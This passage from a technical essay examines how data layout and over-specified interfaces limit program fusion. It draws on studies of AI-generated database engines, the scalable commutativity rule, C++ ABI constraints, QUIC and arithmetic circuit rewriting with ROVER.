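The second layout is the fastest. The third takes 0.2 milliseconds longer but needs only a sixth of the memory. The better choice depends on how much memory the developer can spare and how often the query runs.

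### Why layout is harder to change than code

A compiler can inline a function at one call and leave the other calls alone, but when the layout of data changes, all the code that reads or writes the data has to change at the same time. Suppose an operating system keeps its running programs, or processes, in a hash table indexed by process number. To list all sleeping processes quickly, its developers could add a linked list of the processes in each state. Every function that starts, stops or pauses a process must then update both structures. If the developers overlook one of these functions, finished processes may stay in the lists. Hawkins, Aiken and colleagues (2011) use a process table as an example in *Data Representation Synthesis* and describe the influence of such choices on later code as pervasive.

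Parnas's remedy was to hide the layout inside one module, so that only that module has to change when the layout does. The rest of the program can then access the data only through the module's interface. If the interface returns one row at a time, a query can't skip a block of irrelevant rows, even if the module has sorted the rows.

A compiler also lacks information it needs to choose a layout. The lists of processes speed up one operation but slow down every change of state. Whether they are worth having depends on how often each operation happens, which the source code doesn't show.

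### A layout that lowers the order of growth

*JetStream* (Balasingam, Ngom and colleagues, 2026) describes a layout that makes a query's running time almost independent of the amount of data. The query comes from TPC-H, a standard benchmark of 22 database queries about orders, customers and suppliers. It adds up the revenue from items that shipped in a given year, had a discount within one percentage point of d, and sold in quantities below q. Scanning the table takes time proportional to the number of rows. Sorting the rows by date lets the program skip other years, but the time still grows in proportion.

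An AI agent designed a faster alternative, which keeps a table of running totals for each month. If P(i, j) is that month's revenue from items with a discount of at most i percent and a quantity of at most j, then

revenue for the month = P(d + 1, q − 1) − P(d − 2, q − 1)

Querying a full year takes 24 lookups, whether the database has a thousand rows or a billion. The query ran 126 times as fast as it did on DuckDB, a widely used open-source analytics database.

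The faster query makes updates take more work. The totals cover 11 discounts and 50 quantities, so adding one item can change up to 550 of them, and all code that adds items has to update them. The design also assumes whole-number quantities up to 50 and discounts up to 10%. If a month contains a row outside these limits, the program has to use a slower method.

### Bespoke OLAP

In *Bespoke OLAP*, Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent choose the data layout and write the code for whole database engines. OLAP (online analytical processing) queries summarize large amounts of data. Many companies run the same queries repeatedly with different dates or customers, so the agent received a fixed set of query templates, the permitted values for their parameters, and the data. It wrote a C++ engine that keeps all data in memory and answers only those queries. Other queries go to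 a general-purpose database.

The agent worked in stages:

1. It studied the data and queries, then chose a sort order, encoding and indexes for each table before writing any code.
2. It wrote code to load the data and a separate function for each query template.
3. It optimized each function in four rounds. These used row counts from DuckDB, measurements of the agent's own code, a guide to known optimization techniques, and finally a review in the role of an expert database engineer.
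4. It made the functions run on several processor cores.

The engine kept running with its data loaded while the agent replaced individual functions, so the agent could test a change within seconds. A monitor outside the agent's control undid changes that made the engine slower. Building the TPC-H engine took about 15,000 agent turns, and the result contained about 11,600 lines, including more than 3,000 lines of measurement code.

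For TPC-H, the agent sorted the table of ordered items by shipping date and recorded which dates each block of rows covered, so queries could skip blocks. It packed the four columns that queries add up most often into eight bytes, so the processor could fetch them together. It also copied each supplier's nation into the rows for the items they supplied. This saved one query from looking up suppliers in a separate table, but changing a supplier's nation would mean updating all those rows.

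Wehrstein and colleagues compared the engines with DuckDB and with Umbra, a research database that compiles each query into machine code. Their second benchmark, CEB, asks questions about the IMDB film database. With one processor core and all data in memory, the results were:

| | TPC-H | CEB |
|---|---|---|
| DuckDB, total time | 49.2 s | 19.5 s |
| Bespoke engine, total time | 4.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Speedup over DuckDB | 11.17 | 45.33 |
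| Speedup over Umbra | 7.24 | 9.56 |

The engines beat DuckDB on every query shown and Umbra on all but two. Wehrstein and colleagues left out one CEB query because DuckDB's running time for it varied too much. As the data grew, the speedup over DuckDB was stable on TPC-H but increased on CEB. Wehrstein and colleagues attribute the increase to algorithms with a lower order of growth.

Generating the TPC-H engine cost $276.44 in AI model fees, and generating the CEB engine cost $303.25. Each took 10 to 30 hours. Elsewhere, Wehrstein and colleagues put the cost at "a few dollars", which is too low by a factor of roughly 100. They also suggest that a company could regenerate its engine as often as every night. At $276 a time, that would cost about $100,000 a year, and a run might not finish before morning. As a one-time expense, a few hundred dollars is tiny compared with the cost of the years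 of expert work that a new database engine usually takes.

### What testing missed

Wehrstein and colleagues checked the engines by running each query template with many parameter values and comparing the answers with DuckDB's. They also used smaller versions of the data to catch code with hard-coded rows or counts.

In *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V*, Lao and Trummer (2026) generated new engines with the maintained version of Bespoke OLAP and a different AI model, then searched the code for hidden assumptions. They found wrong answers for 16 of 28 query templates, including 10 of the 22 in TPC-H. The other six came from SEC-EDGAR, a benchmark built from American companies' financial filings.

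Most failures occurred only with data that the database's rules allowed but the test data didn't contain. One function handled at most 64 items per order and gave a wrong answer for an order with 70. Others overflowed when prices were high. But one failure occurred on the original data, where a query about a currency the agent had not tested returned 21 rows instead of 22.

Some of the assumptions may hold for every order a company ever receives. The fast function would be correct if the company's developers wrote the 64-item limit into the specification and the database enforced it. But the agent relied on a pattern in the data that nobody had promised would continue.

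### How much of the gain comes from layout?

Wehrstein and colleagues also ran their agent with a fixed, plain layout that stored each column as a simple array. These are the speedups over DuckDB before and after the agent optimized the code:

| | TPC-H | CEB |
|---|---|---|
| Plain layout, before | 1.26 | 0.57 |
| Plain layout, after | 5.18 | 8.09 |
| Designed layout, before | 2.34 | 2.10 |
| Designed layout, after | 12.35 | 51.40 |

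The final speedups are slightly higher than the headline results, and Wehrstein and colleagues do not explain the difference. On a logarithmic scale, the code written for the plain layout accounts for this share of the gain:

TPC-H: ln 5.18 / ln 12.35 ≈ 65%

CEB: ln 8.09 / ln 51.40 ≈ 53%

The designed layout accounts for the remaining 35% on TPC-H and 47% on CEB. Even with the logarithm, these shares depend on the order of the improvements, because the layout speeds up optimized code more than unoptimized code. It made the optimized code 2.4 times as fast on TPC-H and 6.4 times as fast on CEB, but the unoptimized code only 1.9 and 3.7 times as fast. Using the smaller factors, the layout's share falls to 25% and 33%. Much of a layout's value comes from code that takes advantage of it, so a tool that improves layout and code separately would miss part of the gain.

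Lao and Trummer made a similar comparison with their own system, GenDB-V, in which AI agents write database engines and prove them correct. They didn't let the agents store precomputed results or extra copies of the data. On one thread, the total times they report give these speedups over DuckDB:

| | Plain layout | Designed layout | Share from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H | 7.3 | 35 | 56% |
| SEC-EDGAR | 3.8 | 90 | 30% |

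For one TPC-H query, the designed layout sorted suppliers by account balance. The query needed only the top 100 results, so it could stop before reading the whole list. It took 0.73 milliseconds, compared with 165 milliseconds for the plain layout.

In both studies, even the plain layout differed from DuckDB's own storage, so some of the gain credited to code may come from the change in storage. Balasingam and colleagues avoided this problem by having agents write code that read DuckDB's tables directly. That code was on average only 1.96 times as fast as DuckDB. When the agents could also add data structures such as the running totals above, the average speedup rose to 584 times. On a log scale, code alone accounts for about 11% of that gain, though these agents could use precomputed results, which Lao and Trummer ruled out.

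### What Umbra suggests about automatic fusion

None of these shares is a recovery share for fusion, because AI agents rewrote the code and could choose new algorithms as they did so. Umbra is a closer stand-in for what a compiler can do automatically. The speedups of Wehrstein and colleagues imply that Umbra was 1.54 times as fast as DuckDB on TPC-H and 4.74 times as fast on CEB, so

TPC-H: R ≈ ln 1.54 / ln 11.17 ≈ 18%

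CEB: R ≈ ln 4.74 / ln 45.33 ≈ 41%

These estimates are rough because Umbra and DuckDB differ in more than compilation, including how they store data and plan queries. The estimates also depend heavily on the number of threads. With several threads, the same calculation gives about 11% for TPC-H and 80% for CEB, where the bespoke engine was only 1.87 times as fast as Umbra.

Published speedups for the bespoke engines depend just as much on the test conditions. In August 2026, an early version of *JetStream* (2026) reported that Bespoke OLAP ran TPC-H 12 times as fast as DuckDB. It reported a speedup of 34 times for GenDB, a system without proofs that Lao and Trummer introduced in *GenDB* (2026). In October, Balasingam and colleagues reported speedups of 27 times for Bespoke OLAP and 3.7 times for GenDB, explaining that the earlier version used a single-threaded implementation.

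Much of the remaining gap comes from generality, because DuckDB and Umbra have to answer any query, while the bespoke engines answer only a few dozen. Lao and Trummer's agents also built a general-purpose engine that accepts any query in a subset of SQL. The agents were free to choose its layout and algorithms, but it ran TPC-H only 3.4 times as fast as DuckDB on one thread, compared with 35 times for the specialized code. That is about a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale. More tuning might raise this share, but most of the advantage seems to depend on knowing the queries in advance.

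A modular database could use the same knowledge. If its specification listed only the 22 queries, partial evaluation could remove the code for all other queries. Comparing a general-purpose database with an engine for 22 queries overstates the advantage of integral design, because the two programs have different specifications.

### Tools that change a layout and preserve behaviour

The theory of data refinement explains what makes a layout change correct, and several tools apply it. One approach is to keep the layout out of the program. With RelC, a compiler built by Hawkins and colleagues, a programmer treats the data as a table and writes operations such as "find the process with this number". A separate description specifies which hash tables, lists or trees store the table. RelC generates the code that keeps these structures consistent, so the programmer can change the layout by editing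 the description and recompiling. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a tuner that finds the best layout for a given workload in *An introduction to data representation synthesis*.

Hawkins and colleagues report that code generated by RelC performed about as well as the code it replaced. Separating the layout from the rest of the code therefore slowed programs like theirs little, if at all. RelC can only select from combinations of existing data structures, so it wouldn't add the running totals.

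Cozy searches for data structures and uses an automated solver to check that each candidate gives the right answers. This works for small specifications, but Feser and colleagues found that TPC-H queries were too large. Given six hours per query, Cozy significantly improved only two. One still ran slower than on HyPer, a database that compiles its queries, and the other was too slow to run on the full data.

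Feser and colleagues' own system, Castor, avoids the solver by using rules that rewrite a query and its layout together. When an expert chose the rules, Castor beat HyPer on 15 of 18 TPC-H queries and never took more than twice as long. Castor's automatic optimizer had mixed results and sometimes found no usable layout. When Feser and colleagues gave HyPer stored views and indexes that imitated Castor's layouts, the two systems were about equally fast, so most of Castor's advantage came from layout.

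Castor also avoids the hardest part of the problem. Its data is read-only, so no code has to keep the layout up to date. It optimizes one query at a time and stores a separate copy of the data for each, so the queries don't have to share a layout. Feser and colleagues proved only one of the rewriting rules correct, to show that such proofs are possible.

In Fiat, which Benjamin Delaware and colleagues presented in 2015, developers write a specification in the Coq proof assistant and refine it step by step into a program. Each step produces a proof that Coq checks. One such step replaces an abstract table with a particular data structure. Fiat automates many of the steps for common kinds of queries.

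GenDB-V lets an AI agent invent the layout and then requires a proof that it is correct. The agent writes a condition Rep(S, D), which states when the stored bytes S represent the database D, much like the relation M in He and colleagues' method. If B is the agent's code for storing a database, the agent must prove for all valid databases that

```
Rep(B(D), D)
if Rep(S, D1) and Rep(S, D2), then D1 = D2
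```

The first line means the code produces the layout the agent described. The second means no two databases share the same stored form, so the layout loses no information. Without the second line, an agent could satisfy the first with a condition that is always true.

Rep also lists any facts about the layout that queries may rely on. If the agent divides a column into blocks and stores each block's largest value, Rep includes a statement that no value in the block exceeds the stored one. A query for values above 100 can then skip every block whose stored maximum is 100 or less, and its proof can rely on this statement rather than on the code that built the blocks. This keeps the proofs modular even when the layout serves many queries. But if the layout changes, every proof that relied on the old facts needs revision.

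The need for a proof can affect which layout an agent chooses. For the TPC-H query about discounts, the verified version in JetStream stores a separate total for each combination of date, discount and quantity, in sorted order. A new item changes only one total, which makes the proof easier, but the query has to search for the entries it needs. Across TPC-H, JetStream's verified programs averaged 89 times DuckDB's speed, compared with 584 times for the tested ones. On a logarithmic scale, the verified programs kept about 70% of the tested programs' gain over DuckDB.

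### Features that share a layout

A developer might hope to review a database feature by feature and let a tool work out the best combined layout. Lou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPECDB*, tried generating a database from separate features. They divided nine existing databases into several hundred alternative features, such as ways to store rows or recover from a crash. Given a description of a workload, AI agents select the features it needs, write each one in Rust and assemble them.

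Lou and colleagues found 61 pairs of features that the agents could not specify independently, because each pair depends on a rule that neither feature contains alone. Many databases keep old versions of a row so that readers don't have to wait for writers. One feature determines how each row records the transactions that created and deleted it. Another, the isolation level, determines which changes a transaction should see. Together they need a rule such as this:

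A row is visible if the transaction that created it committed before the reader started and the transaction that deleted it, if any, did not.

SpecDB joins such features into a group with a shared contract. For TPC-C, a benchmark that simulates a wholesaler processing orders, it selected 69 features and formed six groups. The largest group has 13 members, including row versions, locking, crash recovery and several ways of reading tables. A reviewer could still read the features one at a time but would also have to understand the contract that connects all 13.

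The finished database has 23,779 lines of code, about 3% as many as PostgreSQL, a general-purpose database. With ten simulated warehouses, it processed 130 new orders per minute, compared with 128 for PostgreSQL. This rate is a poor measure of speed because the simulated users pause to type and think, which limits how many orders they place. Response times differed more. The generated database took 12.3 milliseconds to process a new order, compared with 13.1 for PostgreSQL, but 11.2 milliseconds to check stock levels, compared with 5.5.

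Lou and colleagues tested the database but did not prove it correct, and it supports only the parts of SQL that TPC-C uses. Almost all its features follow PostgreSQL's design, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining parts from different systems. The agents tried a few ideas from other systems. A rule from MySQL's storage engine for keeping index pages in memory made stock-level checks about 18% slower, and the agents removed it.

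## Interfaces that promise more than their users need

A fused program has to keep every guarantee in its specification, including those that no user needs. Over-specified interfaces might therefore be the main reason that fusion doesn't recover all of the performance of integral design. If so, developers could gain more performance by loosening specifications than by building better optimizers.

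### Why a weaker specification admits more programs

Let S be the set of behaviours that a specification allows, and let S′ be a weaker specification that allows all of these and possibly more. For any program P,

if Vis(P) ⊆ S and S ⊆ S′, then Vis(P) ⊆ S′

Every program that refines S also refines S′, so the fastest known program for S′ is at least as fast as the fastest known program for S.

Suppose a program sorts the records (2, Ann), (1, Bob) and (2, Cem) by number. A stable sort keeps records with equal numbers in their original order, so it can only return Bob, Ann, Cem. A sort that need not be stable can also return Bob, Cem, Ann. If the groups of equal records have sizes m₁, …, m_k, dropping the stability requirement allows m₁! × … × m_k! outputs instead of one. For ten groups of ten records, that is about 4 × 10^65.

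This freedom has a modest effect on speed. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), an engineer's account of replacing a C++ sorting function, reports that the stable version was 10–15% slower and needed extra memory proportional to the length of the list. When a program sorts plain integers by size, equal items are identical, so both specifications allow only one output and the freedom provides no benefit.

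A weaker specification is also harder to build on, because the modules that use it have to work with every output it allows. A module that needs records with equal keys in their original order would have to store each record's position and use it to break ties, which could take longer than a stable sort. Removing a guarantee speeds up the whole system only if few modules have to restore it themselves.

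### Operations that commute

A guarantee can reduce performance much more on a computer with many processor cores. Each core keeps copies of recently used memory in its own cache, in small blocks called cache lines. Many cores can read copies of the same line at full speed, but when one core writes to a line, the others have to fetch the new version. Operations on different cores are conflict-free if no core writes to a line that another core reads or writes.

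Clements, Kaashoek and colleagues connected such conflicts to interfaces in *The scalable commutativity rule* (2013). Operations commute if no caller can ever tell in which order they happened. Their rule is that whenever operations commute, some implementation makes them conflict-free.

The longer journal version, *The Scalable Commutativity Rule* (Clements, Kaashoek and colleagues, 2015), defines this formally. A specification S is a set of permitted histories, which are sequences of calls and responses. Write X ‖ Y for X followed by Y. The operations in Y commute after X if, for every possible future Z and every reordering Y′ that keeps each thread's own calls in order,

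X ‖ Y ‖ Z ∈ S if and only if X ‖ Y′ ‖ Z ∈ S

The full definition requires the same of every initial part of every reordering of Y, because a real program can't wait for later calls before handling the current one.

To prove the rule, Clements and colleagues write a program that contains a script of X and Y. During Y, each thread reads its responses from its own part of the script and touches no memory that another thread uses. If a thread makes a call outside the script, the program starts an ordinary implementation and feeds it all the calls so far. The program doesn't record how the threads' calls interleave during Y, but any order works because no caller can tell the difference. The program is impractical, but it shows that a conflict-free implementation exists.

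### The lowest free file descriptor

When a Unix program opens a file, the operating system returns a number called a file descriptor, which the program uses to refer to the file. POSIX requires this to be the lowest number that the program is not already using. Suppose 3 and 4 are the lowest free numbers when two threads open files a and b:

```
open(a) = 3, then open(b) = 4     allowed
open(b) = 4, then open(a) = 3     not allowed: open(b) should return 3
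```

The number each call to `open` returns depends on the order of the calls, so the calls do not commute and the cores have to coordinate. If `open` could return any free number, the same results would be valid in either order, and each core could assign numbers from its own range. Few applications depend on which number they get.

Clements and colleagues built a research operating system, sv6, that offers both versions. On a machine with 80 cores, the looser version's throughput grew in proportion to the number of cores, while the standard version scaled poorly. On a single core, the two were equally fast, so the POSIX rule did not slow down the single-core machines it was written for.

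They also tested a simple mail server with three looser interfaces. It accepted any free descriptor, let messages between its processes arrive in any order, and started new processes directly instead of first copying the current one. Throughput collapsed beyond a few cores with the standard interfaces, but with the looser ones it was 7.5 times as high on 80 cores as on 10.

### Freedom that Linux did not use

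Clements and colleagues also wrote a tool, Commuter, that works out when pairs of operations commute and generates tests for those cases. Each test checks whether an operating system runs the two operations without a memory conflict. They applied it to 18 POSIX calls for files and memory:

| Version of the study | Tests | Conflict-free on Linux | Conflict-free on sv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13,664 | 68% | 99% |
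| 2015 | 26,238 | 17,206 (66%) | 26,115 (over 99%) |

All these tests cover situations in which POSIX already permits a conflict-free implementation, so over-specification can't explain the 9,032 conflicts on Linux in the later study. Many arose because cores updated a shared count of an object's users. Others came from locks that covered too much, such as one that locked a whole directory when two programs were creating files with different names. sv6 removed nearly all of these conflicts without changing the interface.

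The share of tests passed is a poor guide to everyday speed because Commuter does not weight cases by how often programs encounter them. Linux also has many features that sv6 lacks. Still, expert developers had left a third of the tested opportunities unused, which is evidence against the idea that interfaces are the main limit.

### C++ hash tables and binary compatibility

The standard C++ hash table, `std::unordered_map`, guarantees that a pointer to an element stays valid when the table grows. Implementations therefore usually store each element separately in memory, and a lookup has to follow pointers between them. Storing the elements side by side in one array is faster, but the program then has to move them when the array fills up. *Inside boost::unordered_flat_map* (2022) describes a table that departs from the standard in several ways to run much faster. Boost, the C++ library collection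 that includes it, also offers tables that behave like the standard ones.

A second restriction, the application binary interface (ABI), comes from outside the language standard. Developers often combine files compiled years apart, and these files have to agree on the size and layout of every object they share. *What is ABI, and What Should WG21 Do About It?* (Winters, 2020) explains why the ABI prevents even a change to the hash function. If one file stores an item using the old function and another searches for it using the new one, the search looks in the wrong place.

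Winters (2019), a Google engineer on the C++ standards committee, estimated that a new hash table could improve performance by 200–300% on average without changing how programmers use it. Much of the possible gain was therefore compatible with the documented interface, and only the ABI prevented it. The effect on typical software is smaller, because few programs spend most of their time in hash tables. Winters estimated that the ABI reduces performance by perhaps 5–10% in total, counting all the known improvements it blocks.

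Breaking the ABI would take a lot of work. A recent change of this kind took Google 5–10 engineer-years, even though Google compiles nearly all its code from source. Winters expected a break to take thousands of engineer-years across all C++ users, and did not think any single improvement justified that. The committee was divided and preferred to keep compatibility.

Fusion can avoid this restriction when the compiler has the source code of the whole program, because the table's layout is then an internal detail. But the compiler would have to prove that no part of the program keeps a pointer to an element that might move before it could use the faster array layout. Developers often make that judgement themselves. Drissman (2026), in *std::unordered_map and std::unordered_set*, quotes guidance for the Chromium browser that permits the standard table only where third-party code requires it,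 but adds that Chromium's code still used it widely.

### The order of floating-point additions

Some guarantees exist only because a programmer had to write operations in some order. In the standard 64-bit floating-point format, 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16, so

(10^16 + 1) + 1 = 10^16

10^16 + (1 + 1) = 10^16 + 2

A loop that adds a list of floating-point numbers from left to right specifies a particular pattern of rounding, which the GCC and Clang compilers preserve by default.

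Adding numbers in a fixed order can slow a program considerably. Suppose a processor takes four cycles to complete an addition but can start two every cycle, each on eight pairs of numbers. If each addition has to wait for the previous one, the processor adds one number every four cycles. With 64 separate running totals, it could add 64 numbers in the same time. The gain is smaller for long lists, because main memory can't deliver the numbers that fast.

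Online softmax needs the same freedom to regroup additions. But a fixed order gives identical digits on every run, which makes errors easier to reproduce. A specification could instead require 64 running totals and a fixed way of combining them. That would keep the results reproducible and still allow most of the speedup.

### A round trip that fusion cannot remove

Secure web connections traditionally used two protocols. TCP set up a reliable connection, which took one round trip between the computers, and TLS then set up encryption, which took two more. Merging the TCP and TLS code on each computer would save processing time but no round trips. Removing a round trip requires changing both ends together, as Ensemble's compressed headers did.

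*The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley, Riddoch and colleagues, 2017) describes a Google protocol that replaced TCP, TLS and part of HTTP/2, which handles web requests. A browser's first QUIC connection to a server takes one round trip to set up. The browser stores the server's details, so it can send encrypted data immediately the next time it connects. About 88% of desktop connections skipped the round trip this way.

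QUIC also relaxes TCP's ordering guarantee. TCP delivers all data in a single ordered stream, so one lost packet delays everything behind it, even data that a web page could already use. QUIC divides a connection into independent streams, so a lost packet delays only the streams whose data it carried.

Google randomly assigned users to QUIC or to TCP with TLS. These are the reductions that QUIC achieved for desktop users:

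| | Average minimum round trip | Search time | Share of video time spent buffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 38 ms | 1.3% | 0% |
| United States | 50 ms | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| India | 188 ms | 13.2% | 22.1% |
| Worldwide | – | 8.0% | 18.0% |

QUIC's gains were largest where round trips were long and networks lost more packets. They did not come from more efficient code, because QUIC initially used about 3.5 times as much server processor time as TCP with TLS, and still used about twice as much after optimization.

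Langley and colleagues conclude that layering often reduces performance, and that collapsing the layers helped them find inefficiencies. But separate layers can achieve some of the same savings if their interfaces change. TLS 1.3, a later version of TLS, matches the speed of QUIC's encryption handshake, and the standards body planned to use it as a separate part of QUIC. TCP Fast Open lets a client send data with its first TCP message on a repeat connection, but only as much as fits in that message. Few clients used it, partly because network equipment interfered. Merging code inside each machine could not remove the main obstacle in this example, which was an interface that millions of machines shared.

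### Hyrum's law

Developers who loosen an interface's documented guarantees are not immediately free to change its behavior. According to Hyrum's law, once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviors will have someone depending on it, whether or not that behavior is documented.

Google had this problem with QUIC in October 2016, when it changed one bit in the unencrypted part of each packet. One brand of firewall had been using that part to recognize and block QUIC, which made browsers fall back to TCP. After the change, the firewall let the first packets through and blocked the rest, so browsers chose QUIC and then lost their connections. Google had to reverse the change. QUIC encrypts most of its header partly so that network equipment can't rely on it.

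Sorting caused a longer delay. *Modify std::sort* (nilayvaish, 2022), a proposed change to LLVM's C++ library, reported up to 50% better performance for numbers. Before Google could switch to a new algorithm, its engineers had to find code that relied on the order of equal items, which the C++ standard does not specify. In test builds, they shuffled each list before sorting it. *Changing std::sort* reports that a couple of thousand tests depended on the old order and that fixing them took about a year. Many of these tests compared a program's whole output with a saved copy. In a few places, the engineers temporarily kept the old algorithm to give teams time to adapt.

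### Testing and reviewing a loose interface

An ordinary test exercises only one of the behaviours a loose interface allows, so a program can pass every test and still fail after a library update. Shuffling exposes some of these failures in advance. It also uncovered ordinary bugs at Google, such as code that called a function to find the item at one rank, then called it again for another rank before reading the first result, which the second call could have moved.

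Loose specifications also make it harder to test a fused program against the modular original. Two correct programs can give different outputs, so comparing the outputs item by item produces false alarms. The tester needs a program that checks the output against the specification. For an unstable sort, it would check that the records are in order and that the output contains the same records as the input.

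A proof can cover every permitted behaviour, but reviewers still have to decide whether all those behaviours are acceptable, which is harder than inspecting one expected output. *Changing std::sort* argues that Python, Java and Rust chose better by making their default sorts stable. Rust offers a separate unstable sort for programmers who want the speed, so anyone reading the code can see when a programmer has given up the guarantee of stability.

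### Other limits on fusion

Over-specified interfaces inside a program need not limit fusion, because the fused program only has to preserve the original's visible behaviour. If a program never prints or compares its file descriptors, a tool that merges it with the operating system could ignore the rule that each new descriptor gets the lowest free number. The tool would first have to prove that the numbers never affect anything visible.

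The outer requirement remains, and it can be over-specified too, for example when a company that runs only 22 fixed queries uses a general-purpose database. Narrowing the requirement would help an integral design as well as a fused one.

The optimizer also has to find a faster program, and the Linux results suggest that this is often difficult even when the interface permits one. It is also limited by what it knows about the workload, as it was for data layouts. Clements and colleagues give the example of a counter that tracks how many users an object has, for which two designs satisfy the same specification. If each core keeps its own count, adding or removing a user is fast, but checking whether any users remain means adding up all the counts. Storing the result of that check makes checking fast but slows some removals.

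These cases support the narrower claim that over-specification matters most at boundaries that fusion can't cross, such as those between computers or between files that different organizations compile. Inside a program that a tool can analyze in full, search and missing knowledge of the workload may matter more.

### An experiment to separate the limits

Researchers could test this by varying the specification and the search effort separately. In this invented example, the numbers are running times for fused versions of the same program:

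| | Original specification | Looser specification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard compiler | 100 s | 95 s |
| Long search by AI agents | 80 s | 40 s |

Loosening the specification makes the program only 1.05 times as fast with the standard compiler, but twice as fast with the longer search. Testing only the standard compiler would suggest that over-specification hardly matters, but that compiler was unable to use the extra freedom.

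Clements and colleagues tested the standard call for opening files on both Linux and sv6, but tested the looser call only on sv6. We therefore can't tell how much the looser call would have helped without the rest of sv6's design.

A complete experiment would add a third factor by giving the optimizer a record of the workload in half the runs, making eight combinations. It should use programs from several fields and measure speed on a workload different from the recorded one, so that memorizing the record doesn't help the optimizer. Every fused program would need a proof or an independent check against its specification, because otherwise some of the speed could come from errors.

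Researchers would also need an integral program for each specification, since a looser specification also gives the integral program's designers more freedom. Suppose the modular program takes 200 seconds and the longer search produces the times above. If the best integral program takes 60 seconds under the original specification and 15 under the looser one, R falls from about 76% to 62%, even though the fused program becomes twice as fast. They would therefore have to report running times as well as R.

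## Chips and physical products

Chip designers already review modules and manufacture a merged version of them. They describe a digital circuit in a language such as Verilog, usually at register-transfer level (RTL). An RTL description specifies the registers that store bits and the logic that computes their next values, and it normally consists of nested modules. A synthesis program translates it into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them.

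Reusing modules has the same drawback in hardware as in software. According to *From Physical Devices to RTL Models* (2026), a predesigned component may be larger, slower or more power-hungry than one built for a single purpose.

### Flattening a circuit

Flattening, also called ungrouping, copies the contents of each inner module into the module around it and reconnects the wires, until only one module remains. The synthesis program can then simplify logic that used to lie on both sides of a boundary:

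```
first module:    y = a and b
second module:   z = y and not a
flattened:       z = a and b and not a = 0
```

If the program optimizes each module separately, it has to build the logic for both. After flattening, it can replace z with a constant 0 and remove the rest if nothing else uses y.

Synthesis programs can also move registers across former boundaries, which is called retiming. Suppose signals take 7 nanoseconds to pass through the logic before a register and 3 nanoseconds through the logic after it. The clock can tick at most once every 7 nanoseconds. If the program moves the register back past 2 nanoseconds of logic, both sides take 5 nanoseconds and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.

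Flattening can help with the physical layout too. *RapidStream IR* (2024) gives the example of a module that contains two large layers of a language model. Without flattening, a tool that assigns modules to regions of a chip would have to put both layers in the same region.

*Obfuscating the Hierarchy of a Digital IP* (2022) states that ungrouping typically saves area and improves timing. *Exploring and optimizing the Vivado Flow on large FPGA designs* (2026) tested this option on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can configure after manufacture. Full flattening alone made the timing worse and left the area almost unchanged, but combining it with retiming gave the best timing of all the settings tried.

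This result is weak evidence against flattening. By default, Vivado, the synthesis program used in the test, flattens a design, optimizes it, and then rebuilds the hierarchy. If the baseline used that default, it already had much of the benefit of flattening. Small differences between runs can also be accidental, because synthesis programs are sensitive to irrelevant details such as variable names.

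### Comparing the netlist with the original

An equivalence checker tests whether a netlist still does what the RTL specifies. It first pairs the registers in the two versions. For each pair, it then has two formulas, f and g, for the register's next value, and it asks a solver to find an input x for which

f(x) ≠ g(x)

If no input gives any register or output different values in the two circuits, the circuits behave identically in every clock cycle. A circuit usually has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the solver has to analyze the formulas instead, and it sometimes stops without an answer.

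Retiming makes the comparison harder because the moved registers hold different values from the original ones, so the checker can no longer pair the two. It then has to analyze several clock cycles at once or use a record of which registers the synthesis program moved.

Equivalence checking covers only the logic. Separate programs check that signals arrive on time and that the chip doesn't overheat.

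### ROVER and arithmetic circuits

Skilled engineers still design better arithmetic circuits than synthesis programs do, often by applying a series of small rewrites by hand. *ROVER* (Coward, Drane and Constantinides, 2024) automates this process with rules inspired by designers at Intel.

One rule merges additions. An ordinary adder is slow and large because a carry from the lowest bit may have to travel to the highest. A circuit that adds several numbers can keep the carries separate and combine them once at the end. This is a form of fusion because the circuit never produces the ordinary intermediate sums.

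Even simple algebraic rules hold in hardware only under certain conditions. For example, (A + B) + C = A + (B + C) can fail if the wires are too narrow. Let A = 200, B = 100 and C = 1. An 8-bit wire can carry values only up to 255, so A + B wraps round from 300 to 44, and adding C gives 45. If A + (B + C) is computed with wider wires for its sums, the result is 301.

To find the right condition for a simplified version of this rule, ROVER ran 2,048 equivalence checks, covering all combinations of signed and unsigned numbers with widths up to 8 bits. It then fitted a decision tree to the results. The condition could be wrong for wider numbers, so ROVER also needs a check of the finished circuit.

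ROVER stores the circuit in an e-graph, a data structure that keeps every equivalent version found so far. It can therefore apply a rule that makes the circuit larger and later find a saving that depends on that change. A solver then selects the version with the smallest estimated area.

Coward and colleagues synthesized the original and rewritten code with a commercial program. These are the changes in area when both versions had to meet the same tight time limit:

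| Circuit | Change in area |
|---|---|
| Multiplication with a shift | −63% |
| Intel media circuit | −50% |
| Intel pixel-offset calculation | −23% |
| Signal filter | −22% |
| Multiplication and addition with a shift | −18% |
| Audio decoder | −9% |
| Multiples 7x, 19x and 31x | +2% |
| Multiples 3x, 7x and 21x | +40% |
| Multiples 5x and 93x | +40% |

The largest saving came from changing the order of a shift and a multiplication, which allowed a smaller multiplier. The two 40% increases arose because ROVER minimized area without considering the time limit. It reused intermediate results to save adders, so some additions couldn't start until others had finished. When the limit was on area instead, ROVER's versions of these two circuits were 21–28% faster than the originals.

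The 9% saving for the audio decoder may not be real. In an earlier test, the same researchers made changes with no effect on function, such as renaming a variable, and the synthesized area varied by up to 15%.

Without its own arithmetic optimizations, the commercial program produced circuits that were on average 17.6% larger than with them and 55.8% larger than the circuits from ROVER's code. The commercial optimizations therefore achieved about this share of the total reduction on a logarithmic scale:

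ln 1.176 / ln 1.558 ≈ 37%

This is not a recovery share, because ROVER's circuits also preserve every output bit and are not a separate integral design. The closest thing to an integral design for comparison is an expert's hand-optimized version of the Intel media circuit. ROVER's results were comparable, so R would be near 100% for that circuit.

ROVER's rules still miss some designs that a person could find. A circuit can compute 7x, 19x and 31x with only three adders if it computes 19x as half of 31x + 7x. ROVER used four because none of its rules leads to that identity.

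Proving equivalence was easy for seven of the nine circuits. For the other two, the commercial checker ran for several hours without reaching a conclusion. When ROVER supplied the intermediate versions of each circuit, each one rewrite away from the last, the checker proved all the steps in seconds. Keeping a record of how a tool reached its result can therefore make the proof much easier.

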